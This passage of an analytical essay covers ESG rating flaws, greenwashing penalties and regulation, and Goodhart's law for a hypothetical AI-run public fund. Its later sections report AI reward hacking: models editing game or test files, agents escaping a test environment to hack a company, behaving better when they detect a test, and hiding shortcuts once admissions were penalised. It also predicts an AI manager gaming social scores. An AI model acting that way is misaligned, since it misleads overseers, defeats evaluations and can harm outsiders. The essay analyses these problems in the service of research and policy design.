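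| | Vanguard | Fiducian |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the fund | A$1.03 million (2018–2020) | A$0.64 million (2015–2024) |
| Manager's loss on running the fund | A$1.60 million | A$0.74 million |
| Penalty | A$12.9 million | A$7.3 million |
| Penalty divided by revenue | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Penalty as a share of one year's company or group profit | 49% (2022) | 49% (2024) |

The judge described Vanguard's penalty as "many multiples" of what it had earned from the fund, according to Professional Planner's *Vanguard fined $12.9m for poor screening of ESG fund* (2024). But a manager deciding how carefully to check its claims will also consider the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in 20, a penalty of 12.6 times revenue has an expected cost of only 63% of revenue.

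A fund's revenue is also a poor measure of what its manager stood to gain. Vanguard and Fiducian both lost money on their funds, and Fiducian had launched its fund partly because advisers feared losing clients without one. The benefit came from clients who stayed and bought other products. Neither court estimated this benefit, and the judge in Vanguard's case accepted that it could not be quantified.

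The American penalties look small next to the business at risk. If the clients Invesco feared losing paid an annual fee of just 0.1%, they brought in $370 million a year, and the $17.5 million penalty equalled about 17 days of their fees. This comparison makes the penalty look too small, because Invesco would probably have kept many of those clients if it had reported an honest figure.

German prosecutors based the size of DWS's fine on the total revenue of its parent, Deutsche Bank, ESG Dive reported. Greenpeace called the fine the highest penalty of its kind in Germany, according to AFP's *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). DWS had already set the money aside, so the fine did not affect that quarter's results.

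### What the cases prove

The cases establish that large, well-known managers made false statements about how they chose investments and what they owned. The strongest evidence comes from Australia, where three managers admitted most or all of the allegations and one lost at trial. The cases can't show how common such statements are, because regulators choose whom to investigate.

These cases also don't show that an accurately described ESG fund does any good. Vanguard corrected its error by publishing a new document, and could have kept most of the same bonds. DWS stopped using the label "ESG integrated", according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case*. The Fiducian judgment lists three steps the company could have taken: change the fund's objectives, change its documents or change its investments. Only changing the investments would have moved any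 money, and even that might have had little effect on the companies.

The cases also do not show that companies gamed their ratings. BHP and Woodside did not mislead anyone about being in mining or gas. The raters were not at fault either. MSCI told Vanguard what the screen left out. The SEC faulted DWS because nobody could show whether analysts had looked at the ESG ratings, but it did not claim the ratings were wrong.

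### New rules for raters

A score can differ from a company's impact because of different definitions, bad measurement, gaming or false statements by funds. The rules governments have introduced since these cases began address some of these causes much better than others.

An EU regulation on ESG raters has applied since July 2026. Raters that sell in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) or an equivalent approval. They must publish their methods and state whether a rating measures financial risk to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. If they combine environmental, social and governance scores into one, they must disclose the weights. The regulation also restricts the other services a rater can sell, to limit conflicts of interest.

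These requirements mostly address differences of definition. They don't make raters agree, and the regulation bars the authorities from interfering with a rater's methods. But investors can now find out more easily that one firm's AAA means something different from another's.

The regulation also does a little to improve measurement. A rater must notify a company before first publishing a rating of it, so that the company can point out factual errors. This should catch some mistakes, but it also gives companies a formal opportunity to argue for a better score.

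The UK has passed legislation under which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) will regulate ESG raters from June 2028. The FCA's proposals address similar issues, including transparency, conflicts of interest and internal controls.

### Fund names and categories

ESMA's guidelines on fund names have applied to new funds since November 2024 and to existing ones since May 2025. A fund with a term such as "ESG", "green" or "social" in its name must invest at least 80% of its assets to meet its stated environmental or social aims. If the name includes "ESG", "sustainable" or an environmental term, the fund must also exclude companies that get at least 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil or 50% from gas.

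The guidelines address false statements and would make a fund like WisdomTree's easier to catch, because a regulator can compare its holdings with a fixed list of exclusions. But the exclusions depend on the words in the fund's name. Terms such as "social" trigger only a shorter list, covering tobacco, certain weapons and serious breaches of international standards. A European fund called "Social Aspirations" could therefore still hold oil companies, unless its own documents promised otherwise.

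The 80% test also relies on aims the fund sets for itself. A fund that promises to hold highly rated companies can pass by buying them, even if those companies have gamed their ratings.

The EU has no general official quality labels for ESG funds. Since 2021 its disclosure rules have separated funds that "promote" environmental or social characteristics (Article 8) from those that have sustainable investment as their objective (Article 9). Managers soon advertised these article numbers as if they were grades. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing them with three categories: "sustainable", "transition" and "ESG basics". At least 70% of a fund's investments would have to follow the strategy of its category. The new rules would apply 18 months after the law takes effect, so funds don't have to follow them yet.

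The UK went further with voluntary labels, available to funds since July 2024. To use the "Sustainability Impact" label, a manager must explain how its investments should cause a particular improvement, and then measure the result. Most of the other rules require only that a fund own what it claims to own. The manager still chooses the measure and reports its own results, so it could set itself the kind of easy target that boards set for executives.

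### Green claims to consumers

A European directive on green marketing has applied since 27 September 2026. It bans vague environmental claims, such as "eco-friendly", when the seller can't demonstrate excellent environmental performance. It also bans sustainability labels that aren't backed by a public authority or an independent certification scheme, and claims about a whole product or business that are true of only part of it. Invesco's inflated percentage was a mistake of that last kind, although the directive protects consumers, not professional investors.

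Two other provisions address greenwashing by ordinary companies. Companies can no longer tell consumers that a product is carbon neutral because they have bought carbon credits. They also can't advertise a future environmental target unless they have published a detailed plan that an independent expert checks regularly, which should make it harder to take credit for a target and then quietly drop it.

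The directive mainly addresses false or unsupported statements. Its rule on targets comes closest to dealing with gaming, because it requires some evidence behind a promise. But the rule covers only marketing to consumers, so it generally doesn't apply to a target that appears only in a report for investors, where a rater would look for it. More specific EU rules on financial products take precedence where they conflict with the directive. The Commission also proposed a law that would have required companies to have their green claims checked before using them, but it stalled in June 2025.

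### The American position

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for ESG raters, and the SEC has scaled back its efforts to regulate ESG funds. It had already dissolved its ESG task force when it penalised Invesco, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *SEC ESG Enforcement Is Still Alive*. In June 2025 the SEC dropped a proposal that would have made ESG funds disclose more about their strategies.

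The most relevant remaining rule is the Names Rule, which the SEC extended in 2023. If a fund's name suggests an ESG focus, at least 80% of its assets must fit that focus, as the fund reasonably defines it. In 2025 the SEC postponed the compliance deadline to June 2026 for large fund groups and December 2026 for small ones. The older ban on misleading investors, which the SEC used against Invesco and DWS, is still in force. Both rules address false statements by funds, but the older ban protects investors only if the SEC chooses to enforce it.

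None of these American or European rules properly addresses gaming. Tarn Mill breaks no law when it publishes a truthful safety policy that makes no machine safer, and a fund that buys the mill for its new A rating can describe its holdings accurately. The European regulation may even help the mill a little, because raters must now publish more about what earns a high score.

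## What happens when a powerful optimiser pursues an imperfect social score?

Fund managers, executives and local officials have tried to do well on social measures using fairly ordinary tools. An AI manager could compare far more options and pursue each one much more intensively. Whether that makes an imperfect score more harmful depends on the score's flaws and on who reacts to it.

### Choosing the top scorer

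The first case is a fund that only picks companies, while the companies don't react to their scores. We can assume that each score is the company's true conduct plus a random error unrelated to that conduct. The score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from conduct. If two raters measure the same conduct with independent errors of the same size, the correlation between their scores equals that reliability. Taken at face value, Berg and colleagues' average correlation of 0.54 would then mean that 54% of the variation in a rating comes from conduct.

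With bell-shaped (normal) distributions, the best estimate of a company's conduct is then:

expected conduct = average + 0.54 × (score − average)

If the average is 50 and Tarn Mill scores 70, its expected conduct is 60.8. On that estimate, 10.8 points of its 20-point lead are real and 9.2 are luck. Companies reach the top partly because they behave well and partly because errors happened to raise their scores.

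A fund that buys the top tenth of companies by score still gets 73% (the square root of 0.54) of the improvement it would get if it could see their conduct directly.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to some theoretical problems in AI, calls this the easiest version of Goodhart's law to beat, because an investor can simply discount the scores. But multiplying every lead by 0.54 leaves the ranking unchanged. Discounting helps an investor choose between companies only if some scores are more reliable than others. A company with a 20-point lead and a reliability of 0.3 has an expected real lead of 6 points, while one with a 15-point lead and a reliability of 0.6 has an expected real lead of 9.

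### Why 54% is optimistic

The raters' scores agree partly because they all reflect how polished companies' reporting is. If polish makes up a third of the variation the scores share, conduct accounts for only 36% of the total variation, and Tarn Mill's real lead shrinks to 7.2 points.

The calculation also assumes that huge errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same set-up, a measure equal to the goal plus an error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very good conduct, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with worse conduct.

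In an invented example, the scores of 99% of companies have a reliability of 0.54. The other 1% have scores distorted by a misplaced decimal point or a mix-up of units, and their typical error is ten times the standard deviation of conduct across companies. Scores and conduct are both given here in those standard deviations. A company that scores 3 above average is probably a good one, with expected conduct 1.6 above average. A score of 7 above average is almost certainly a data error, and the company's expected conduct is only about 0.1 above average.

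This matters more for an optimiser that searches more widely. Here is the expected conduct of the top scorer, depending on how many companies the fund compares:

| Companies compared | Ordinary errors only | 1% gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

A wider search finds a better company when the scores contain only ordinary errors, but when a few errors are gross, it mostly finds the companies with those errors. A person would notice negative water use at a paper mill, but a plausible error is harder to spot. Raters that cap their scores or use percentile ranks limit how much an error can raise a company's score, although a badly mismeasured company can still reach the top of the scale. Raw quantities such as tonnes of carbon have no such cap.

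### Four ways for a measure to fail

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In ESG terms they look like this:

- **Regressional:** the measure is imperfectly related to the goal, so the top scorers are partly lucky. This is Tarn Mill's 9.2 points.
- **Extremal:** the relationship holds in the ordinary range and changes outside it. Low staff turnover usually suggests contented workers. If the AI fund owned nearly every employer, turnover could fall to almost nothing because workers had nowhere else to go.
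- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together without the measure causing the goal. Safe mills tend to have detailed safety policies, but writing a policy doesn't guard a machine.
- **Adversarial:** someone manipulates the measure on purpose, as Volkswagen did with its software.

Extremal failures particularly worry AI researchers because they can appear suddenly as a system gets more powerful. *Embedded Agency* points out that this suddenness makes them harder to anticipate. Years of good results with a weak optimiser would be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, because the weak one never left the range in which the measure worked.

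An investor can reduce the regressional problem by gathering better data about companies as they are, but this is not enough once companies respond to the score.

### Paying for points

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw effort away from the rest. The same analysis applies to a company that can raise its score by real improvement or by gaming.

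Suppose that a company earns *w* for each extra point. It chooses how much real effort *e* and cosmetic effort *g* to add, each measured by the points it produces, so the score rises by *e* + *g* but conduct improves only by *e*. The cost is:

(*a*·*e*² + *b*·*g*²)/2 + *k*·*e*·*g*

Here *a* measures how quickly real improvement gets expensive, and *b* measures the same for cosmetic effort. The last term measures how much the two interfere with each other. If Tarn Mill's only safety engineer also has to write the sustainability report, every hour spent on the report makes real safety work harder to fit in, so *k* is positive.

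The company adds each kind of effort until the next unit would cost as much as it earns:

*a*·*e* + *k*·*g* = *w*

*b*·*g* + *k*·*e* = *w*

Solving the two equations gives:

*e* = *w*(*b* − *k*)/(*ab* − *k*²)

*g* = *w*(*a* − *k*)/(*ab* − *k*²)

This holds as long as *ab* is greater than *k*². Now let real improvement be four times as costly as cosmetic effort, so that *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and set the payment *w* at 1:

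| Interference (*k*) | Change in conduct | Cosmetic effort | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.40 | +1.20 | +1.60 |
| 0 | +0.25 | +1.00 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.13 | +0.93 | +1.07 |
| 1 | 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.29 | +1.43 | +1.14 |

When *k* is 0, only a fifth of the gain in the score is real, but the neighbours are still better off than before. When *k* is 1.5, the score rises by 1.14 while conduct falls below where it started, because the mill has taken its engineer off the machines to write about them.

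Which case applies depends on whether *k* is smaller or larger than *b*. If the mill begins with cosmetic effort alone, it stops at *g* = *w*/*b*. At that point, the interference has raised the cost of the first unit of real effort to *k* × *w*/*b*. This cost is less than the payment *w* only if *k* is less than *b*. Otherwise, the mill saves money by cutting real effort.

Doubling the payment *w* doubles every number in the table after the first column. A stronger reward therefore does more good when *k* is small and more harm when *k* is large, which is a good reason to be careful with powerful incentives. In the last row, a weak bonus for safety scores would be better than a strong one, and no bonus would be better still.

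When *k* is negative, as in the top row, the two kinds of effort help each other. This would happen if writing a safety policy made the managers find out which machines had no guards. Rewarding paperwork then leads the mill to make more real improvement than it would if the two kinds of effort were unrelated.

The ESG record doesn't show the value of *k*. Cornaggia and Cornaggia's finding that scores rose with no detectable fall in toxic releases is consistent with *k* close to *b*, but also with a real improvement too small for their data to show. The value of *k* probably differs by subject. Green investment, where companies did more of what they had promised, looks more like the upper rows than business ethics does.

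### Funds that aim at one rater

Disagreement between raters makes gaming less profitable, but *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (Rudkin, 2026) shows that it can also discourage useful effort by funds.

In Rudkin's model, two funds compete for investors while two raters score the funds' portfolios. Each fund starts from an ordinary benchmark portfolio and can change it in two ways. Common effort *x* moves the portfolio towards what both raters reward. Specific effort *r* moves it towards what one rewards and the other marks down. The scores are:

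score from rater 1 = √(1 − Δ/2) × *x* + √(Δ/2) × *r*

score from rater 2 = √(1 − Δ/2) × *x* − √(Δ/2) × *r*

Δ measures how much the raters' methods differ. When Δ is 0, the raters reward exactly the same changes. As Δ rises, a unit of common effort earns fewer points from both raters, and a unit of specific effort earns more from the rater it targets.

Each fund has some loyal investors, who lean towards one rater's view of ESG, and competes for others who on average have no preference. If the funds earn a fixed amount per investor, Rudkin's formulas and illustrative settings give these results for a fund:

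| | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Common effort | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Specific effort | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Score from the rater it favours | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Score from the other rater | 0.21 | 0.10 |

More disagreement among raters makes the fund specialise in one rater's criteria, but even that rater gives it a lower score. The uncommitted investors do not value a portfolio built for one rater, so the fund gains too little from specialising to make up for the weaker reward for common effort. Fewer people invest, and in the version of the model where funds set their own fees, fees fall too.

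The conclusions can reverse if greater disagreement makes investors attend much more closely to their preferred rater. Specialising also lets people with different priorities find a fund that suits them. Rudkin therefore finds that aligning the raters' methods benefits society only when what they both reward is valuable enough. Rudkin also warns against treating specialisation as greenwashing, since a real change in a portfolio can raise its score with one rater and lower it with another.

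A little evidence supports the fall in participation. Rudkin cites a 2026 study by Quotb and colleagues, in which a one-standard-deviation rise in disagreement between MSCI, LSEG and Sustainalytics was associated with a 1.3% fall in abnormal trading volume. But that study is about trading in companies' shares, which is quite different from people choosing a fund. The model covers only what funds own, so it doesn't include companies that could improve their behaviour or pretend to.

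An AI fund with a single objective would be at the far end of Rudkin's scale, with Δ at 0. It would put all its effort into that objective and waste none on playing one rater off against another. Everyone would then depend on the objective being right. In the model, common effort improves the real outcome only if what the raters agree on is related to that outcome, and competition between funds does not ensure that it is.

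### From reward models to agents

Machine learning has studied the same problem with much better data, because researchers can rerun an optimiser many times and measure what it does.

An early example is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second system that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The study used one reward model as a stand-in for the true goal and trained others to imitate it. It then optimised answers to score well on the imitations. As optimisation continued, the scores from the imitations kept rising, while the score from the original reward model rose at first and then fell.

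The paper describes how this might happen without deliberate manipulation. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give long answers higher scores, and the optimiser then produces long answers that aren't more informative. The paper also notes that its systems were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warns that its results might not apply to stronger ones. Newer systems have since shown why that caution was sensible in 2022.

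In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 never won by normal play but hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to hack it in 36% of its 123 runs. The test was harsh because cheating was the only way to win. But a fund manager with a social target it can't meet would be in much the same position, as some of the Chinese officials were.

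Training can teach this behaviour quickly. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming puzzles, but left it able to overwrite the function that tested its answers. In every run they observed, it learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps, without being told to cheat or shown how. By the end, it cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation.

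More capable models also take the grader into account. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites earlier evidence that o3 reasoned more about how it would be graded as its main training run went on. *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. A habit picked up blindly in training would not depend on those beliefs.

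The consequences can affect outsiders. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Do the newest models still cheat?

The best ones now do this much less often in at least some tests. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published a comparison based on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. It counted both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

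*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of its tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. InternetUA gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Some of the most capable models gamed their tests least, so reward hacking isn't a fixed property of powerful systems, and developers can evidently do a lot to reduce it.

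Even a low rate of gaming may be too high for a fund manager. At 0.8%, a system that made 1,000 comparable decisions a year would game about eight of them. Most decisions would encourage gaming less than a test designed to do so, but a system that managed most of an economy would make far more than 1,000 decisions a year.

A model may also behave better when there are signs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to encourage it to take a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When a line at the start of the instructions identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made hardly any difference (57% and 53%).

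The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still uncomfortably similar to the Volkswagen case, although here nobody seems to have designed the response to the test.

The test results differ, much as ESG ratings do. Gray Swan gave Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same rate, 4.1%. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice describes, Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. The two tests contain different tasks and may define cheating differently, so both could be accurate. But a buyer who saw only one test would judge the models' relative trustworthiness differently depending on which test it was.

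### Penalising the admission

One way to catch a model gaming its task is to read its written reasoning, where it may describe the shortcut it is about to take. Google's experience suggests that it is a mistake to penalise the model for such descriptions.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that such a penalty reduced open mentions of shortcuts while unmentioned shortcuts became more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report, which come from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

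If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made it less likely to mention them.

This is only one small run, but the result fits what happened with corporate emissions targets. The press punished Kraft Heinz and FedEx for admitting failure and ignored most of the companies that stopped mentioning their targets. In both cases the admission drew the penalty because it was the part people could see.

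If an AI fund's designers penalised every note that mentioned a flattering number, the AI manager might stop mentioning such numbers in its notes but still produce them. This would be a serious problem, because the manager's written reasoning would be the closest thing to the internal emails that regulators used against ESG funds.

### Writing for machine readers

Companies have already started to adapt their reports to automated readers. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied this change in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*. Machine downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly filings rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's page for the working paper (2020).

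Companies began by formatting their filings so that software could process them more easily. In Cao and colleagues' 2020 summary, filings whose expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher were 0.24 standard deviations easier for machines to read. Other downloads had no such link to machine readability. This kind of adaptation is mostly harmless, and probably useful, since investors traded on these filings sooner.

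In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial documents, and trading firms widely adopted it to measure the tone of texts. After 2011, companies with many machine readers began to avoid the words on the list, but not words that only an older, general dictionary counted as negative. A general trend towards cheerfulness would have affected both sets of words, so the comparison is good evidence that companies were writing for the algorithm. Their managers also spoke in more positive and excited voices on calls with investors, although that result has no similar before-and-after test.

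The 2023 version adds a second event, the release in 2018 of BERT, a language model that processes words in context. Companies with more machine readers again adopted a tone that the software would rate as less negative. BERT has no list of forbidden words, but anyone can download it, run a draft through it and edit the draft until the result improves, so replacing a word list with a language model doesn't end the gaming.

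The response was stronger at companies that needed outside finance, which had more to gain from a good impression. It was also stronger where the risk of lawsuits was low, according to the abstract published by Cao's university. That matches the effort model, in which legal risk would raise *b*, the cost of cosmetic effort.

These studies measure how companies describe themselves to financial readers. They don't cover ESG scores or show that the companies misled anyone, and a company can avoid the word "loss" while reporting the loss accurately in its accounts. The same method would be a good way to test an AI system that rates sustainability reports. A tester could give the system two reports on Tarn Mill with identical injury figures, one written plainly and the other by a communications agency. Any difference between the two scores would show how much the polished writing affected the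 rating.

### Harder to fool, and better at fooling

An AI manager would have advantages over today's raters in assessing evidence. It could compare a mill's reported releases with satellite readings, purchase records and complaints from people downstream. It could routinely track a polluting plant to its new owner, which took Duchin and colleagues a research project. It would probably not give a mill credit for a two-page safety policy if the maintenance records showed that the mill hadn't acted on it.

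The AI would also assess every company itself, so a quirk in its judgement would affect all of them, whereas a quirk in one human analyst's judgement affects only the few companies that analyst covers. Companies could search for such quirks by testing drafts on a similar model. The AI's errors would then not be independent, and averaging its judgements over many companies or years would not remove them.

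The harder problem is that the AI manager would also run the companies that write the reports. If its objective penalises recorded injuries, the manager lowers its own score by finding an unrecorded one. It would use its skill at detecting false figures for the fund's benefit only if its objective or training made it prefer accurate figures to favourable ones.

The effort model gives some idea of what else would change. AI makes reports, policies and questionnaire responses easier to produce, so *b* falls. Suppose again that *a* is 4 and *w* is 1, and let *k* be 0.6. With *b* at 1, the reward improves conduct by 0.11. If *b* halves and nothing else changes, the same reward worsens conduct by 0.06.

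But *k* might fall too. If software writes the sustainability report, Tarn Mill's engineer can go back to the machines. With *k* at 0, real effort is *w*/*a*, so cheap gaming doesn't reduce it, but it does remove most of the information from the score. If *b* is 0.1, only about 2% of a rise in the score is real. The mill has become safer, but an outsider looking at its score could hardly tell it apart from a mill that hasn't.

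A good AI system might also lower *a* by finding cheaper ways to make the mill safe, which is the best argument for wanting a powerful optimiser. If real improvement cost as little as cosmetic effort, with no interference, half of every gain would be real.

So an AI manager would probably be both harder to fool and better at gaming the score. Which mattered more would depend mainly on whether it gained from the errors it found. Better AI should improve the scores of a rater with no stake in the result, at least until the companies it rates have equally good AI. When a manager both produces the data and earns the reward, greater ability seems at least as likely to make the score less trustworthy as more.

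An AI trained never to cheat could still choose a plan because the plan's forecast is wrong. Suppose an honest manager compares 10,000 investment plans and chooses the one with the best forecast for health and pollution. If a few of the forecasts contain gross errors, the chosen plan is likely to have one of them, and a manager that compared a million plans would be even more likely to choose such a plan.

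## What should the social and environmental terms of an AI fund measure, and who should measure them?

Nobody has yet built a public fund that owns most of an economy and is managed by an AI system, so any claims about how the AI would respond to a social measure are inferences. Evidence from ESG investing supports some of these inferences better than others.

### How far the ESG record carries over

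Much greenwashing by funds was meant to win or keep clients. Invesco overstated its ESG assets while it feared losing $370 billion of business, and other managers made their portfolios look better on ESG measures just before reporting dates. A public fund has no clients to attract, so it would mostly lack this motive. But it would still answer to politicians who could replace its manager, and they might like good-looking numbers as much as investors do.

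The fund could also get better data than a rater can. A rater that finds no injury rate for Tarn Mill has to guess, while an owner can order every mill to count injuries the same way, including contractors' injuries, and can read the maintenance logs.

An AI fund would also control the companies, so the weak influence of ESG funds on corporate conduct is a poor guide to the influence it would have. A social term might have a very large effect, for better or worse, depending on what it measured.

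Other differences would make gaming easier. If the fund owned the raters too, they might favour its companies, as KLD did with firms that shared its owner. Today, a company with a high rating from one rater may get a low one from another, lose customers to a rival or attract a sceptical investor who bets against its shares. Few of those checks would remain if one fund owned the rater, the rival and most of the shares, so a bad measure could stay in use longer.

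The manager would have both a reward tied to a number and control over the number, like the Chinese officials who under-reported air pollution.

### Norway's fund

The closest existing comparison is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas revenue abroad. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages it. The fund held $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025 and owned an average stake of 1.5% in 7,200 companies, according to Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability.

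The objective of Norway's Government Pension Fund has no social term. In *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Finance asks for the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. It states that the fund is "not a policy tool" for anything but long-term saving, and that political priorities belong in the government budget.

Ethical rules limit how the manager can pursue that objective. The current version, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), covers products such as tobacco and nuclear weapons, companies that depend heavily on coal, and conduct that creates an "unacceptable risk" that a company contributes to harms such as serious human rights violations or severe environmental damage. A five-member Council on Ethics investigates.

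Until November 2025, the Council on Ethics could recommend that Norges Bank exclude a company from the fund. The bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice between 2015 and 2025, according to *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. The Norwegian parliament voted to suspend exclusion decisions after the fund's exclusion of the American machinery maker Caterpillar drew disapproval from the US State Department, IPE reported. For now, the council tells the bank which companies it is concerned about, and the bank can talk to them, vote its shares or sell on investment grounds.

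These rules are temporary. The Norwegian government appointed a committee to review them, and it reported on 15 October 2026. The committee proposed that the council keep assessing companies but let Norges Bank decide how to respond. The bank would normally try to influence a company before excluding it (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). The committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases (Tveitdal, *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, 2026). The government planned to consult the public before making its own proposal, and several parties had already objected (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026).

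Norges Bank can't run a company or write its sustainability report when it owns only 1.5% of it. The AI fund could do both, but it would have few buyers for its shares, so it would usually have to reform or close a harmful company instead of excluding it from the fund.

### What proposals for public AI funds cover

Recent proposals for public funds deal mainly with who owns AI companies and who receives the profits. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, equal to 50% of their stock and payable in shares. Sanders estimates that this would create a fund of about $7 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that the tax would apply to any company that reaches $200 million in annual AI sales.

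Sanders's social aim is for the government to use its votes and an equal share of board seats "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes this passage before arguing for a different approach. The aim relies on the judgement of board members, who could recognise a harm that no one had thought to measure. Judging case by case works for a few AI companies, but an AI manager making thousands of decisions a day would need a written statement of what counts as hurting citizens.

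According to betterthanrandom's *Wind of change*, OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would receive voluntary donations of shares from AI companies and pay dividends to Americans. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also supports a state equity fund. In its simulation, foreign owners who reinvest untaxed automation profits end up with nearly 70% of a country's capital, and a public fund helps slow this. As described, all three plans would spread wealth or power more widely, but none gives the fund a measured social target, so the comparison of possible targets below is mostly inferred from the ESG record.

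### Why a ranking fails an owner of everything

An average of peer rankings can't show whether a whole industry has improved. In an industry of *n* companies without ties, Refinitiv's scores run in equal steps from 0.5/*n* to (*n* − 0.5)/*n*, so their average is always 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether every company halved its injuries or doubled them.

Weighting the scores by company value allows the average to move, but it can move for the wrong reason. Suppose Tarn Mill makes up half the value of a four-company paper industry. It has €100 million of revenue and releases 100 tonnes of chemicals a year, and its pulp line accounts for €20 million of the revenue and 80 of the tonnes. The fund transfers the line to Holm, a chemical company it also owns, which has €900 million of revenue and releases 900 tonnes. For simplicity, assume the companies' values stay the same.

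| Paper maker | Share of value | Tonnes per €1m of revenue | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn Mill | 1/2 | 1.00, then 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Second company | 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Third company | 1/6 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Fourth company | 1/6 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| **Simple average** | | | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| **Average weighted by value** | | | **0.375** | **0.625** |

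Tarn Mill moves from last to first among the paper makers. Holm's figure rises only from 1.00 to 1.07 tonnes per €1 million, so it may keep its place among the chemical companies. The two companies' combined releases are still 1,000 tonnes after the transfer.

Ranking companies against foreign competitors would reduce the problem in industries where the fund owns only a small part of the world market. Rankings would also help the fund decide which mill to look at first. But a manager told to maximise its companies' average rank would have little reason to make the whole industry safer.

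### Where harm could still go

A total for everything the fund owns avoids this problem, but it can still fall when harm moves somewhere that it doesn't cover.

The fund could reduce its own emissions by shifting them to another country. It might close a cement works that emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and import the same amount of cement from a foreign works that emits 120,000. The fund's total would fall by 100,000 tonnes, but global emissions would rise by 20,000. The designers could count emissions from imports, but would then depend on foreign data.

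Harm can also move to households. If the fund's bus company closes rural routes, it may cut its emissions by 500 tonnes a year while its former passengers emit 900 tonnes driving to work. If a delivery company replaces its employees with self-employed drivers, a driver who breaks her leg no longer counts as an injured employee.

Harm can also move to a category that nobody measures. A factory can replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one that is just as poisonous. A warehouse can cut its accident rate by dismissing anyone who seems likely to get hurt. It can also store waste in a lagoon that will leak long after the manager's results have been measured.

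A manager could do some of this without trying to hide anything. Suppose that in one region 10 in every 1,000 workers suffer serious abuse and all the cases come to light. In another, 30 do, but only a tenth of cases come to light, so the records show 3. A manager that picks suppliers with the least recorded abuse will choose the second region. Norway's experience suggests this is a realistic worry. The Council on Ethics can't always send investigators to the places with the worst working conditions, because doing so isn't safe. It also found information scarce when companies from the Gulf states and more shares from China entered the fund.

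### A commercial rating

The fund's designers could license ratings from a firm such as MSCI and reward the AI manager when they rise. The manager would most likely game the ratings as companies already do, by adopting the policies, targets and committees that earn marks. It could issue a well-written safety policy at every company it owned within hours.

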